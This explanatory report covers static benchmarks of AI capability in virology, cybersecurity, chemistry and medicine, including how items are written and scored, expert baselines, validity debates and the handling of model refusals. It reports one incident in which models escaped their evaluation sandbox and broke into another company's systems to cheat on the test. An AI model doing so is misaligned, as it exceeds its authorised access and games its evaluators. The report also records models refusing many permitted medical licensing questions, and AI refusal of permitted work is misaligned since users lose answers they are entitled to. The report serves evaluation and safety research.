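# Static benchmarks of AI capability in sensitive domains: what written tests measure, how they are combined into indices, and when they predict real use

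## What static benchmarks are and where they are used

A static benchmark is a fixed set of questions or short tasks with a fixed scoring rule, which a tester runs on an AI model with no human user and no changing environment. It resembles a written exam, in which every candidate answers the same questions and a marker uses an answer key to give a percentage score. Most static benchmarks test large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers publish the scores when they release a model, and government institutes use them to track what models can do. These scores also make up much of the public evidence on AI capability in virology, chemistry, cybersecurity and medicine.

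One question in a benchmark is an item. Here is an invented one. A student spreads baker's yeast on a plate of nutrient jelly, leaves the plate in a refrigerator for two days and finds no colonies; four explanations follow, and the key marks "the plate was too cold" as correct. A model that picks this explanation gets 1 for the item and any other model gets 0. The score is the average over all *n* items:

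score = (x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ) / n, where each x is 1 or 0.

A model that answers 150 of 200 questions correctly scores 75%. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Humanity's Last Exam* page shows the results behind such scores in a grid, with a row for each model and a column for each of 1,792 items. Each cell records a right or wrong answer, or is still empty. Averaging a row gives the model's score, and averaging a column gives the share of models that got the item right, which is a first rough measure of its difficulty.

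Some static benchmarks ask for written replies instead of multiple-choice answers. HealthBench, from the AI company OpenAI, consists of 5,000 conversations about health. The model writes the next reply in each, and a second model grades that reply against criteria that physicians wrote. The test is still static because the earlier messages are fixed and no patient responds to the model's reply.

A sensitive domain is a field in which AI capability could cause serious harm through misuse or error. Misuse is the main worry in virology and cybersecurity, while in medicine the worry is more often error, such as bad advice about a dose that injures a patient. Much of the knowledge in these fields is dual-use, meaning it can be used to help or to harm. For example, knowing how to work out why a cell culture died helps a vaccine maker, but it would also help someone trying to grow a dangerous organism,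 and a test score for that skill doesn't distinguish between the two uses.

### From general exams to tests for hazardous fields

In September 2020, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues released MMLU (Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a set of four-option questions in 57 subjects, from school mathematics to law. The subjects included virology, computer security and professional medicine, so sensitive domains were a small part of this general exam from the start. OpenAI's GPT-3, the largest model in that first study, answered about 44% of the questions correctly, compared with 25% expected from guessing. The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium (2026) report in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* that the leading models score above 90%, too high for the test to tell them apart well.

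Harder exams followed, including GPQA, which David Rein and colleagues published in 2023. Its graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry are hard to answer with a web search. According to the *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* page from Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, experts with doctorates scored 65% on GPQA, while skilled non-experts with web access scored 34%. Most testers now run only GPQA Diamond, which contains 198 of the hardest questions.

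The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and Scale AI, a data company, released Humanity's Last Exam in January 2025. Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* (2026) describes how they chose the questions. Specialists around the world made more than 70,000 attempts at writing a question, and the organisers tested each one on several leading models and discarded any that the models could answer. About 13,000 questions remained, which reviewers cut to 2,500. The best model at launch, OpenAI's o1, scored 8.3%. Removing the questions that leading models could answer almost guaranteed a low first score, so the 8.3% partly reflects this selection as well as the difficulty of the subjects.

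Other groups meanwhile wrote tests for single sensitive domains. Medicine had one early because licensing exams already existed, and Di Jin and colleagues assembled MedQA from them in 2020. In 2024 Nathaniel Li and colleagues released WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, with 3,668 multiple-choice questions in biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical security. It is called a proxy because the questions cover knowledge close to the hazardous kind but leave out the hazardous knowledge itself. Three more tests appeared the same year. LAB-Bench, by Jon Laurent and colleagues, covers practical biology research, such as reading figures and correcting protocols. CyberMetric, by Norbert Tihanyi and colleagues, has 10,000 questions on cybersecurity, and ChemBench, by Adrian Mirza and colleagues, has more than 2,700 on chemistry.

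The Virology Capabilities Test, which Jasper Götting and colleagues published in 2025, is narrower than any of these. Its 322 questions are about troubleshooting virology experiments. Developers still use it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which reports the company's pre-release tests, includes an evaluation with it. Governments rely on similar evidence. According to *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, the UK AI Security Institute reported in 2025 that leading models had outscored human specialists on a variety of biology and chemistry tests.

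### Where current models stand

GPQA Diamond is saturated, meaning that the best models score too similarly for the test to separate them. Among models released before November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra leads Artificial Analysis' ranking with 96.3%, or about seven wrong answers on 198 questions. The 65% for human experts comes from GPQA's larger original pool, so the two figures are not directly comparable. Vals AI, another testing company, has retired the test and labels its *GPQA Diamond* (2026) page "archived". In its September 2026 ranking, the ten best models scored between 93.18% and 95.45%, a difference of four or five questions. Artificial Analysis no longer counts GPQA in its overall index, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, but still includes 1,000 questions from Humanity's Last Exam.

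Humanity's Last Exam still separates models by score. By February 2026 the top score had reached 48.4%, set by Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, and Artificial Analysis' *Humanity's Last Exam Benchmark* has since recorded 61.4% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Human experts score around 90% in their own fields, according to Live Science, but no single person could come near that across the whole exam.

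These percentages depend on the test conditions. In a comparison that R&D World (2026) compiled from the developers' own figures, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 41.4% on Humanity's Last Exam without tools and 52.2% with them. Anthropic's Mythos 5 scored 2.2 points higher than the company's earlier Mythos Preview without tools but 0.2 points lower with them, so even which of the two ranks higher depends on whether they can use tools.

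Safeguards also make scores harder to interpret, especially in sensitive domains. When Artificial Analysis (2026) tested Claude Fable 5 in June, Anthropic's safety system diverted flagged questions to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, in about 8% of tasks. Most of these were science questions from exams such as GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam. The published score therefore partly reflects Opus 4.8's answers.

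According to Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam Text Only (Preview)*, a high score on Humanity's Last Exam would demonstrate expert-level performance on closed-ended scientific questions, but would not by itself suggest that a model can do research independently.

### Other ways to test a model

Static benchmarks are one of four common methods for finding out what a model can do in a sensitive domain.

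| Method | What happens | What the tester observes |
|---|---|---|
| Static benchmark | The model answers a fixed set of items | Whether each answer meets the scoring rule |
| Agentic evaluation | The model uses tools over many steps to complete a task | Whether it completes the task |
| Expert red-teaming | Specialists try to draw harmful output from the model | What a determined person can get it to produce |
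| Uplift study | People attempt a task, some with the model and some without | How much more the people with the model achieve |

Cybersecurity illustrates the difference between the first two rows. In a written item, the model might have to identify which of ten lines of harmless code fails to check the length of its input. In an agentic evaluation, it gets a computer and has to carry out a task on it. OpenAI ran GPT-6 Astra on two tests of whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack, and it scored 100% on ExploitBench and 42.4% on ExploitGym. Results can therefore also depend heavily on the choice of tasks in agentic evaluations.

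Red-teaming involves people, but only to probe the model. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, object that these exercises stop as soon as harmful content appears. Testers seldom ask whether anyone could act on the content or find the same information through an ordinary web search.

An uplift study addresses both questions. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend that every such study measure three things: people working with ordinary tools such as search engines, the model working alone, and people working with the model. They express the result as a ratio,

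U = HAI / H,

where HAI is the performance of people with the model and H that of people without it. If 10% of participants finish a task unaided and 25% finish it with the model, U is 2.5. If nobody finishes unaided and somebody does with the model, the ratio has no finite value, and they propose to treat the case as a warning flag of its own. The ratio does hide the starting level: a rise from 1% to 5% and a rise from 10% to 50% both give U = 5, and few people would worry about them equally. A static benchmark offers, at best, a version of the model-alone measurement. It contains no information about either group of people.

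### Why written tests are so common here

In sensitive domains, testers mostly cannot measure uplift directly on the real task. It would be irresponsible to let a novice try to produce a dangerous virus with a chatbot's help just to see whether they succeed. Much of the other direct testing would be illegal, since treaties ban biological and chemical weapons, and breaking into a stranger's network is a crime whatever the purpose. Testers therefore use safe substitutes, and written questions are among the safest.

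Hands-on testing can be dangerous even inside a laboratory. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal cybersecurity evaluation had escaped their isolated environment, reached the internet and broken into systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, where they obtained information that helped them cheat on the evaluation. CSIS concludes that safe tests cannot perfectly reproduce the settings that matter most, such as classified networks and advanced laboratories, and that after such failures they should not. A model that answers multiple-choice questions without tools has no comparable way to reach outside systems.

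Static benchmarks are also faster to run than large studies with human participants. A tester can put a fixed set of questions to a new model on the day of its release. A large human study can take months to plan, run and analyse, as Vaccaro and colleagues point out, while new models arrive far more often. By the time the study is published, the model it tested may be two versions old.

Results on a stand-in task may not predict results on the real one. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that, at a minimum, results on a stand-in should explain more than a quarter of the variation in results on similar tasks not used to fit the prediction (an out-of-sample R² above 0.25) before anyone draws conclusions from it. This is a low standard, as it allows nearly three quarters of the variation to go unexplained. It also applies only to safe tasks, so researchers must still judge whether the prediction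 holds for the dangerous one.

### From an item to a claim about real use

A statement such as "this model could help a beginner in a virology laboratory" is the last step in a chain of inference that runs from a test item to a score, an ability, a composite and then real use. The yeast question can illustrate this chain.

The step from item to score requires a correct answer key and a scoring rule that gives credit for correct answers and nothing else. The step from score to ability requires that a model get the yeast question right because it can diagnose a failed experiment, not because it met the answer in its training data or spotted that one option was longer than the rest. A test's construct validity is the degree to which it measures the ability it is said to measure. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) names four other things that affect the strength of the inference from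 score to ability: saturation, leaked questions, sensitivity to prompt wording, and the use of one model to grade another.

The next step is to combine scores from several benchmarks into a composite index, a single number such as the Epoch Capabilities Index or the averages in Stanford's HELM project. This number can represent several abilities only if they rise and fall together closely enough that a high average does not hide a weakness or strength in the field that matters. Many safety arguments skip this step and draw a conclusion about virology directly from a single virology test.

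The last link, to real use, holds only if people can get the ability out of the model and put it to work, and if nothing else, such as missing materials or unpractised hands, is what stops them. Vaccaro and colleagues propose to put numbers on it with a regression that predicts uplift from benchmark scores,

U ~ β₁BM₁ + β₂BM₂ + … + βₙBMₙ,

where each BM is a model's score on one benchmark and each β is the weight that score deserves as a predictor. To estimate the weights, researchers would need sound uplift studies on a good number of models. The studies that Vaccaro and colleagues found were few, and many had too few participants or no control group.

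## How questions are written to test one subskill

A real task such as growing cells in a laboratory requires many abilities, and no single question can test them all. Test writers therefore split the task into component abilities, or subskills, and decide which ones a written question can test. They write questions, ask other specialists to check them, and discard any that are too easy or that a web search can answer. Human experts then answer the remaining questions to provide a score for comparison. GPQA, WMDP, LAB-Bench and the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) were each developed using some or all of these steps.

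| Benchmark | Items and format | Checks on the items | Human scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 448 questions with four options; 198 in the Diamond subset | Two experts answered each question; skilled non-experts tried it with web access | Experts 65%, non-experts 34% |
| WMDP | 3,668 questions with four options | At least two experts from different organisations; removal of sensitive questions | Collected later by other researchers |
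| LAB-Bench | 2,457 multiple-choice questions in eight categories | Review by the authors (literature questions); 20% held back to detect leaks | A separate score for each category |
| VCT | 322 questions, 221 with an image; multiple-choice or open answer | Double-blind review; removal of questions that non-experts could answer with a web search | Experts 22.1%, on questions from their own specialisms |

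### Splitting the task

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) bases its questions on threat models, which describe, stage by stage, how someone might misuse a language model. The cybersecurity model has four stages: learning about the target, finding a weakness and preparing to exploit it, breaking in, and keeping control afterwards. The paper lists 2,225 cybersecurity questions, divided unevenly among these stages. Finding and preparing to exploit weaknesses, often the hardest part of an attack, has 1,455 questions. Learning about the target has only 21, so a model could get all of them wrong and lose less than one percentage point on its cybersecurity score.

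FutureHouse, a research organisation that aims to automate science, instead split biology research into everyday jobs. *LAB-Bench* (Rodriques, 2024) lists these as finding facts in papers, their supplementary files and databases, reading figures and tables, handling DNA and protein sequences, and correcting protocols (the step-by-step instructions for an experiment). The eighth category, Cloning Scenarios, combines several of these jobs in problems that FutureHouse expected to take a trained molecular biologist at least ten minutes each. The categories also vary in size. *EMBL AI Librarian* (2026) counts 600 sequence questions and 33 cloning scenarios in the public part of the benchmark, so an average over all the questions would barely reflect performance on the hardest category.

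Cai recommends in *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals* that each test measure one specific capability, so that testers can combine several into a suite for a particular threat and recombine them if the threat changes. A low score is then easier to interpret because fewer abilities could be responsible for it. But no test in the suite shows whether a model can carry out the whole task.

### Asking around the hazardous part

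Some subskills are easy to write questions about, but the questions would be too dangerous to publish. Li and colleagues instead asked about knowledge that is a precursor to, a neighbour of or a component of the hazardous kind. Suppose an examiner wanted to know whether someone could make a wedding cake but was not allowed to mention wedding cakes. The examiner could ask about creaming butter and sugar (a precursor), fruit loaf (a neighbour) or icing (a component).

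The team immediately removed any questions that experts flagged as sensitive. Two more specialists checked every biology and chemistry question for sensitive content, and lawyers assessed the set against US export controls. The paper reports 4,157 questions, while later work such as *ICCU* (2026) uses 3,668.

Li and colleagues also used the removed questions to test whether the public ones are a good proxy for more dangerous knowledge. They kept 122 sensitive biology questions private and gave them to two open models, both before and after training meant to erase hazardous knowledge. Each time, the models scored about as well on the private questions as on the public ones. This is evidence that the public questions track more dangerous knowledge, but it covers only two models and one field. Both sets were multiple-choice, so the result does not show whether a model can use the knowledge.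 Li and colleagues think a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help with misuse, but one with a high score may still be unable to combine its knowledge into a working sequence of steps.

### Writing, checking and filtering

SecureBio, a Boston non-profit that works on biological threats, developed VCT. According to its paper *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, 68 virologists wrote more than 500 questions drawn from their own laboratory work. All had at least a year of graduate-level research experience, and the average was nearly six years. Other experts reviewed and edited each question without knowing who wrote it. SecureBio then removed questions that non-experts could answer by searching the web, leaving 322.

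In its brief to question writers, SecureBio defines a difficult question as one that needs information even a trained biologist from another field could not easily find through a fairly serious literature review. It also forbids writers to draft questions with a language model, partly to keep the questions out of training data.

GPQA used a similar filter. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), the non-experts who scored 34% spent more than 30 minutes per question on average, with unrestricted web access. The Diamond subset contains only questions that both experts answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong. This removes many ambiguous questions, but the same experts cannot supply a baseline for Diamond because they would score 100% by construction.

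For LAB-Bench's ProtocolQA category, writers take a published protocol, change or omit a step, describe the poor result and ask what to correct. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, doubt that these planted errors resemble the ones people make in laboratories. They add that someone with bad intentions could look up the correct protocol. They consider VCT substantially more informative about biological risk than LAB-Bench or WMDP, whose questions often remind them of a science quiz. They base this on reading the questions rather than on a comparison with what people can do. Some models can also guess WMDP answers from shortcuts in the options.

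Answer keys can be wrong even after experts check them. FutureHouse reported in July 2025 that about 30% of the chemistry and biology answers in Humanity's Last Exam were probably wrong. Justen (2025), in *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks*, ran 27 models on eight tests and found that scores on some, including WMDP's biology questions, levelled off well below 100%, which suggests mistakes in the questions.

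One remedy is to use more reviewers. OpenAI's *Introducing LifeSciBench* reports that 453 outside specialists, 97% of them with doctorates, agreed more than 96% of the time that the tasks were realistic, well grounded and useful. However, GPQA's experts had to answer questions without seeing the key, which is harder than approving them.

### A worked example

The following invented item tests troubleshooting. A student wants to separate the dyes in green food colouring. She draws a pencil line near the bottom of a strip of filter paper, puts a dot of colouring on it and stands the strip in a glass of water. After 20 minutes the water has climbed to the top of the paper, but the strip has no colour on it and the water in the glass is faintly green. A photograph taken at the start shows the strip in the glass. What went wrong?

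- A. She took the strip out too early.
- B. The dyes do not dissolve in water.
- C. The dot was below the surface of the water.
- D. The pencil line blocked the dyes.

The answer is C. Recall provides two facts, that rising water carries dyes up the paper and that pencil neither dissolves in the water nor stops the dyes. Reasoning rules out A, because the water had already reached the top, and B, because the water turned green. Image reading provides the direct evidence, because only the photograph shows that the waterline was above the pencil line. A strong reasoner could reach C by elimination without the photograph, so a correct answer would not prove that a model can read images. A careful writer would test the item without the photograph and add a wrong option that only the photograph can rule out.

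A tester could separate the three contributions by writing three versions of many such items. One asks only for the principle, another describes the waterline in words, and the last shows the photograph. If a model scored 90%, 80% and 55% on them, that would suggest it lost 10 points to reasoning about a case and another 25 to reading the image. This inference holds only if the versions are otherwise equally hard. Comparing VCT's 221 image questions with its 101 text-only questions would not separate the contributions, because the two sets are about different problems.

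*LABBench2* (Laurent, Bou and colleagues, 2026), the successor to LAB-Bench, includes versions of this sort for questions about scientific figures. The model receives the figure alone, the whole paper, or neither, in which case it has to find the paper first. The new benchmark also replaces most multiple-choice questions with open answers. Models scored 26 to 46 points lower on it than on matching parts of LAB-Bench, but most of the questions are also new, so the drop reflects both the change in format and harder content.

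The food-colouring item would fail the filters described above because a web search for the symptoms would quickly find the answer. It also leaves out much of what the student needs, such as the dexterity to place a small, neat dot on the paper without smudging it and the persistence to try again after a third failure. Above all, she learns from the question that something went wrong and what the relevant clues are. In a real laboratory, she might have thrown away the green water without noticing it.

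SecureBio concedes that asking a detailed troubleshooting question already takes some expertise, but argues that tutorials, manuals and AI models can teach a beginner enough to ask one. VCT does not test that earlier stage. Cai also points out that VCT measures only single-turn conversations, in which the model never has to ask for a missing detail.

### What the expert baselines mean

VCT's best-known result compares AI models with virologists. The virologists averaged 22.1%, even though they could use the internet and answered only questions matched to their declared specialisms. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% on the whole test in April 2025 and beat 94% of the virologists on the questions each had answered. Newer models have outscored every expert who took the test.

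The scoring partly explains why experts score only 22%. In the multiple-response version, a test-taker has to select all the correct statements and no others. Someone who judges each of five statements correctly 75% of the time, independently, gets the whole question right only 0.75⁵ ≈ 24% of the time. SecureBio offers another explanation. Each answer in the key is a consensus among a few virologists, and individual experts were worse at identifying that consensus than expected, while leading models were good at it. If so, the test partly measures agreement with the field's majority view, which is useful for a troubleshooter but is not quite the same as being right. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a similarly low expert baseline, 21.1%, for the 107 text-only questions in the revised July 2026 version.

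How a model compares with experts also depends on which experts set the baseline. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), from OpenAI, reports two baselines for an unpublished troubleshooting test: 80% for the consensus of a group of experts and 63% for the 80th-percentile individual with a doctorate. Every model it lists scored between the two, so OpenAI could truthfully have written either that its models beat most individual experts or that they fell short of the expert consensus.

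Test-takers' effort and tools can push a human baseline too high or too low. LAB-Bench's human test-takers could use any tool except AI chatbots, while the models had none. But many of the same people did not think the Cloning Scenarios questions were worth their time, and Rodriques warns that their score may be unreasonably low for trained biologists. For LAB-Bench's literature questions, FutureHouse paid bonuses that rose with the score, according to *Language agents achieve superhuman synthesis of scientific knowledge* (2024). But it collected only 266 human answers to 248 questions, or about one each, which is too few to tell whether a wrong answer came from a hard question or a careless reader.

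Small samples are a common weakness in comparisons with human experts. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting such tests, asks developers to state how many people took part, what they were expert in and how the developer recruited them. SecureBio's 2026 assessment of GPT-5.5 shows why these details matter. On SecureBio's World Class Biology test, the model outscored every expert except one, who had answered only two questions.

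*TasteVal* (2026), a test of judgement in AI research, used a stronger human baseline. Its developers recruited 24 researchers with directly relevant experience and paid each to study the field for 4 to 16 hours beforehand. At least two people attempted every task, and only the best attempt counted. This baseline is fair for testing whether a model matches good specialists, but a typical specialist would score lower.

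Baselines of this kind also have a limit that more funding cannot remove. In *When AI outgrows our best scientists*, Donoughe points out that once models outperform the most capable scientists, those scientists can no longer write a reliable answer key. SecureBio has already seen a few cases in which models' answers consistently differed from VCT's key. Donoughe suggests asking models to predict the results of new experiments, then using those results as the answer key.

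### Construct validity

A carefully written test with a good baseline may still fail to measure the intended ability (that is, it may lack construct validity). Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed how benchmark papers address this problem. They collected 46,114 papers from leading machine-learning and language-processing conferences up to 2024 and narrowed them to 445 that introduced a benchmark for language models. A team of 29 specialists then read these and recorded the ability each benchmark is meant to measure, the task used to measure it, the scoring method, and the claim based on the scores.

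| Practice | Share of the 445 papers |
|---|---|
| Defines the ability | 78.2% |
| Presents evidence that the benchmark is valid | 53.4% |
| Compares models with a human baseline | 32.4% |
| Uses uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |
| Uses a complete real-world task | Under 10% |

The 16.0% figure is the most serious of these for anyone comparing models. On a test of 100 questions, a four-point gap between two models can easily be chance, and most papers gave readers no way to judge whether it was. The definitions had problems too. Nearly half of the definitions given (47.8%) were of contested ideas such as harmlessness, and 61.2% of the benchmarks targeted an ability with several parts. Bean and colleagues recommend measuring such parts separately. Their example is GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that is supposed to test reasoning but also requires reading comprehension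 and arithmetic, so a model might fail a problem because it is weak in any of the three.

When two of the review's coders rated the same paper, their agreement was only moderate (0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The review also leaves out tests that companies release without a conference paper, and VCT appeared too late to be included. The percentages therefore describe academic benchmarks in general, not those in sensitive domains in particular.

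Two of the review's criteria are still hard for those tests to meet. Content validity requires that the items cover every important part of the ability, but VCT omits some virology that SecureBio considered too hazardous. Discriminant validity requires that scores not simply follow scores on tests of other abilities, but Cai reports that scores on biology tests have risen in step with those in other fields. This makes it hard to show that VCT measures virology troubleshooting rather than general ability, though it does not make the test invalid, since a generally better model should also be better at virology.

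### The dispute over tacit knowledge

The sharpest disagreement about validity in this area concerns tacit knowledge, which people seldom write down or cannot easily put into words. Olvera argues in *Tacit Knowledge* that it is a major obstacle in laboratory work and that most tests of AI models miss it. The essay's first example is pipetting, or moving small measured amounts of liquid. A protocol may say "pipette gently", but how gently depends on the liquid, the volume and the instrument, and students sometimes need more than 50 attempts. Experienced workers can also smell a contaminated culture before anything looks wrong under a microscope, and judge from the slight cloudiness of a solution whether its DNA concentration is in the right range. Olvera says VCT goes far beyond textbooks but considers it an open question whether it captures enough tacit knowledge to predict real-world capability.

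SecureBio argues that much of this knowledge is unwritten but could be written down. Virologists pass it on in lab meetings and hallway conversations, and VCT's contributors turned some of it into questions on which other experts could agree. Models did well on these questions, which SecureBio attributes to fragments of the knowledge scattered across papers, online forums and patents. Donoughe, who led the organisation's AI group, adds that scientists tend to overestimate how hard their knowledge is to write down. The essay gives no figures for this and leaves the question of how much knowledge is truly tacit to further research.

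Part of the dispute comes from using "tacit knowledge" to mean several things. Sandbrink (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse*, distinguishes three kinds. Somatic tacit knowledge is physical, such as the muscle memory for using a pipette. "Weak" tacit knowledge consists of undocumented tweaks that someone could describe if asked. "Communal" tacit knowledge emerges when specialists from different fields combine what they know. Sandbrink expects AI assistants to help with the weak and communal kinds but to leave the somatic kind largely unaffected. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026) supports the first part of that prediction, finding that language models could infer the unstated rules behind experts' decisions and write them out as steps that novices could follow.

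SecureBio therefore has good evidence that text can test weak and communal tacit knowledge. VCT cannot measure how much of laboratory work these two kinds account for, because its contributors could only write questions about what they could put into words. Ho and Berg agree that multiple-choice tests generally miss somatic knowledge, but they suspect that sceptics overstate its importance, since expert virologists do not seem to rank it above other obstacles. Settling the matter requires physical experiments, such as a wet-lab trial in which novices do the work themselves.

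## How answers become a score

Two testers can give the same questions to the same model and report different scores. Each has to decide how to word the request, how long to let the model work, how to find the answer in its reply and how to mark it. Even a test as simple as GPQA Diamond leaves all of these decisions to the tester.

### One run, step by step

The tester begins with a prompt template, the fixed wording around every question. *Why benchmarking is hard*, by the research group Epoch AI, compares the GPQA Diamond templates in four common software packages. Two require the reply to end with "Answer:" and a letter, while the other two are looser. The packages also have different default temperatures, which control how randomly the model chooses each word. At 0 it takes the most probable word, and at 1 it sometimes takes a less probable one. Epoch AI tried several templates and temperatures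 with OpenAI's gpt-oss, and the average scores ranged from 74% to 80%. That spread could be chance, because scores varied about as much when the setup stayed the same.

Current models write out their reasoning before they answer, so the tester also chooses a reasoning budget, which consists of an effort level and a maximum reply length. The larger gpt-oss model needs room for more than 32,000 tokens (word fragments) on GPQA Diamond. Some of the companies that host it have lower limits, and a reply cut off before the answer scores zero. Another host never received the effort setting, so the model did equally well at all three levels. Epoch AI considers the host the biggest source of variation in results, especially for open models, which anyone can download and run.

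A program then looks for the answer in the reply. The one in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) tries five text patterns in order, such as "the answer is" followed by a letter, and then uses a small language model to identify the letter. If the two results differ, the language model's is used. Stricter programs can produce scores below chance. Epoch AI recorded 15% for Yi-34B-Chat on GPQA Diamond, where random guessing would earn 25%, because answers in the wrong format got no credit. Formatting errors are more common on questions without answer options. According to *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026), Llama-3 70B misformatted its answers to more than 60% of open mathematics questions, while medium-sized and large models often made almost no such errors on multiple-choice questions.

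Short written answers can also be marked wrong because of their wording. *AusClinBench* (2026), a test of Australian clinical policy, gave credit only to answers that exactly matched the key. When its developers checked the apparent reasoning failures by hand, many were correct answers worded differently. One model had lost the point for writing "2-6" with a longer dash. The developers converted such items to multiple choice, and on one of them the number of models that answered correctly rose from none to 27 out of 28, though seeing the options may also have made the question easier.

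Finally, the tester repeats the whole run and averages the results, usually over 8 to 32 runs for GPQA Diamond. Epoch AI found that most developers' own GPQA scores were close to its independent results, which shows that careful testers can agree on a test this simple. For tests of hazardous knowledge, readers often lack the details they would need to check a score. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares developers' reports with the STREAM standard. Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro at least partly met no more than 5 of 19 applicable criteria for any one test. Developers also report different variants of VCT, so two published VCT scores may not be comparable.

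### Guessing and partial credit

The same percentage means different things in different formats. A guesser gets 25% on questions with four options and one correct answer. VCT's all-or-nothing questions have 4 to 10 statements. Someone who tosses a coin for each of *k* statements gets the whole question right with probability 1/2ᵏ, which is 6.25% for four statements and about 0.1% for ten.

A standard correction puts formats on a common footing. If *p* is the score and *c* is the score that guessing would earn, then

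corrected score = (p − c) / (1 − c).

After correcting for guessing, random guessing scores 0% on average and a perfect test-taker still scores 100%. GPT-3's 44% on MMLU falls to 25%. A score of 61% can fall a lot or hardly at all, depending on the question format.

| Format | Guessing earns | 61% after correction |
|---|---|---|
| Four options, one correct | 25% | 48% |
| Four true-or-false statements, no credit unless all are right | 6.25% | 58% |
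| Ten true-or-false statements, no credit unless all are right | 0.1% | 61% |

The formula treats every answer as either known or guessed blindly, so it doesn't account for partial knowledge. A model that can always rule out two of four options, but is never sure which of the other two is right, scores 50% by guessing between them, or 33% after correction.

All-or-nothing marking gives no credit for answers that are nearly right. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Partial-Credit Gap*, tested models on Vietnam's school-leaving exam, which includes questions made up of four true-or-false statements. Qwen3.5-27B judged 92.6% of the statements correctly but got all four right in only 81.0% of the questions. If its mistakes had fallen at random, it would have got about 74% of the questions completely right (0.926⁴), so the mistakes must have clustered in the same questions.

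The exam itself gives partial credit: 0.10 points for one correct statement, 0.25 for two, 0.50 for three and 1 for all four. Random guessing earns an average of 0.306 points, more than it would on a four-option question, even though full marks are much harder to get by luck. *SPM-Bench* (2026), a microscopy test, discourages guessing by giving proportional credit for an incomplete selection but nothing if it includes a wrong option. In *INS-ActBench* (2026), a test for actuaries, giving half credit for incomplete selections clearly raised every model's score, which suggests that the models missed correct options more often than they chose wrong ones. Whether incomplete answers deserve credit depends on the use, since a partial list of possible causes can still help someone troubleshoot an experiment, while leaving out one of a patient's allergies could be fatal.

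### Free-text answers

Free-text questions are hard to answer correctly by guessing, but the answers have to be graded, often by another language model. SecureBio's World Class Biology has 96 such questions, each with a rubric listing points that an answer must include and points that it must not. For the food-colouring question, an answer would have to mention that the dot was under water, and it would fail if its explanation was that the dyes did not dissolve.

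The choice of grader often makes little difference. In *IDP-Bench* (2026), a privacy test, two grader models scored the same Llama model's answers at 82.3% and 83.9%. *JFinBench* (2026), which includes essays from Japanese financial exams, also reports closely matching scores from a second grader. The instructions to the grader can matter more. In *AgentJudgeBench* (2026), changing one grader's temperature moved its results by at most 0.6 points, but changing the format of the instructions moved them by more than 5 points for one pairing of grader and graded model. None of these tests is about biology, where a grader may also lack the specialist knowledge to recognise a good answer that the rubric does not cover.

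### When the model refuses

Models often decline questions about dangerous subjects, and the tester has to decide how to count the refusals. There are two common scores:

raw score = correct answers / all questions

refusal-corrected score = correct answers / questions answered

*Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues, 2026) shows how far apart raw and refusal-corrected scores can be. Fable 5 refused 222 of the 1,273 questions in MedQA, the medical licensing test. Its raw score was 79.7%, the lowest of four models, but its refusal-corrected score was 96.6%, slightly above the best of the others. If it had answered every question, it would have scored between 79.7% (all 222 wrong) and 97.2% (all 222 right).

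Correcting the score for refusals changes the mix of questions it covers, because refusals are not a random sample. On MedQA, 92.3% of the refused questions came from the basic science part of the licensing exam, compared with 45.1% of the answered ones. The refused questions do not seem to have been especially hard. The other three models all correctly answered 215 of the 258 questions that Fable 5 refused or got wrong, so the correction is probably fair in this case.

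A score based only on the questions a model answers is much less reliable when the model refuses most of a test. SecureBio's Human Pathogen Capabilities Test (HPCT) covers laboratory work on pathogens that experts consider especially open to misuse. According to SecureBio, Claude Opus 4 refused more than 90% of it but did better on the rest than GPT-5.5, which scored 64.7% and refused almost nothing. If a model refuses exactly 90% of a test and gets 70% of the remainder right, its score on the whole test could be anything from 7% to 97%, depending on how it would have done on the questions it refused.

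The missing answers may also be the ones that matter most. *BioFirewall* (2026) reports a screening task with 100 stand-ins for toxins and 100 benign sequences. Claude Sonnet 5 refused 57 of the stand-ins and 37 of the benign sequences, so its remaining answers under-represent the toxin stand-ins. The *Beam Model Technical Report* sensibly recommends reading a corrected score together with the raw score and the refusal rate.

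Counting refusals as wrong answers has the opposite fault, since it treats a model's unwillingness to answer as a lack of knowledge. A model might score low this way and still give the answers to anyone who bypasses its safeguards. Testers also disagree about what happens to a blocked question. Artificial Analysis reported a switch to an older model, but Okonkwo and colleagues found no sign of one in 1,945 refusals.

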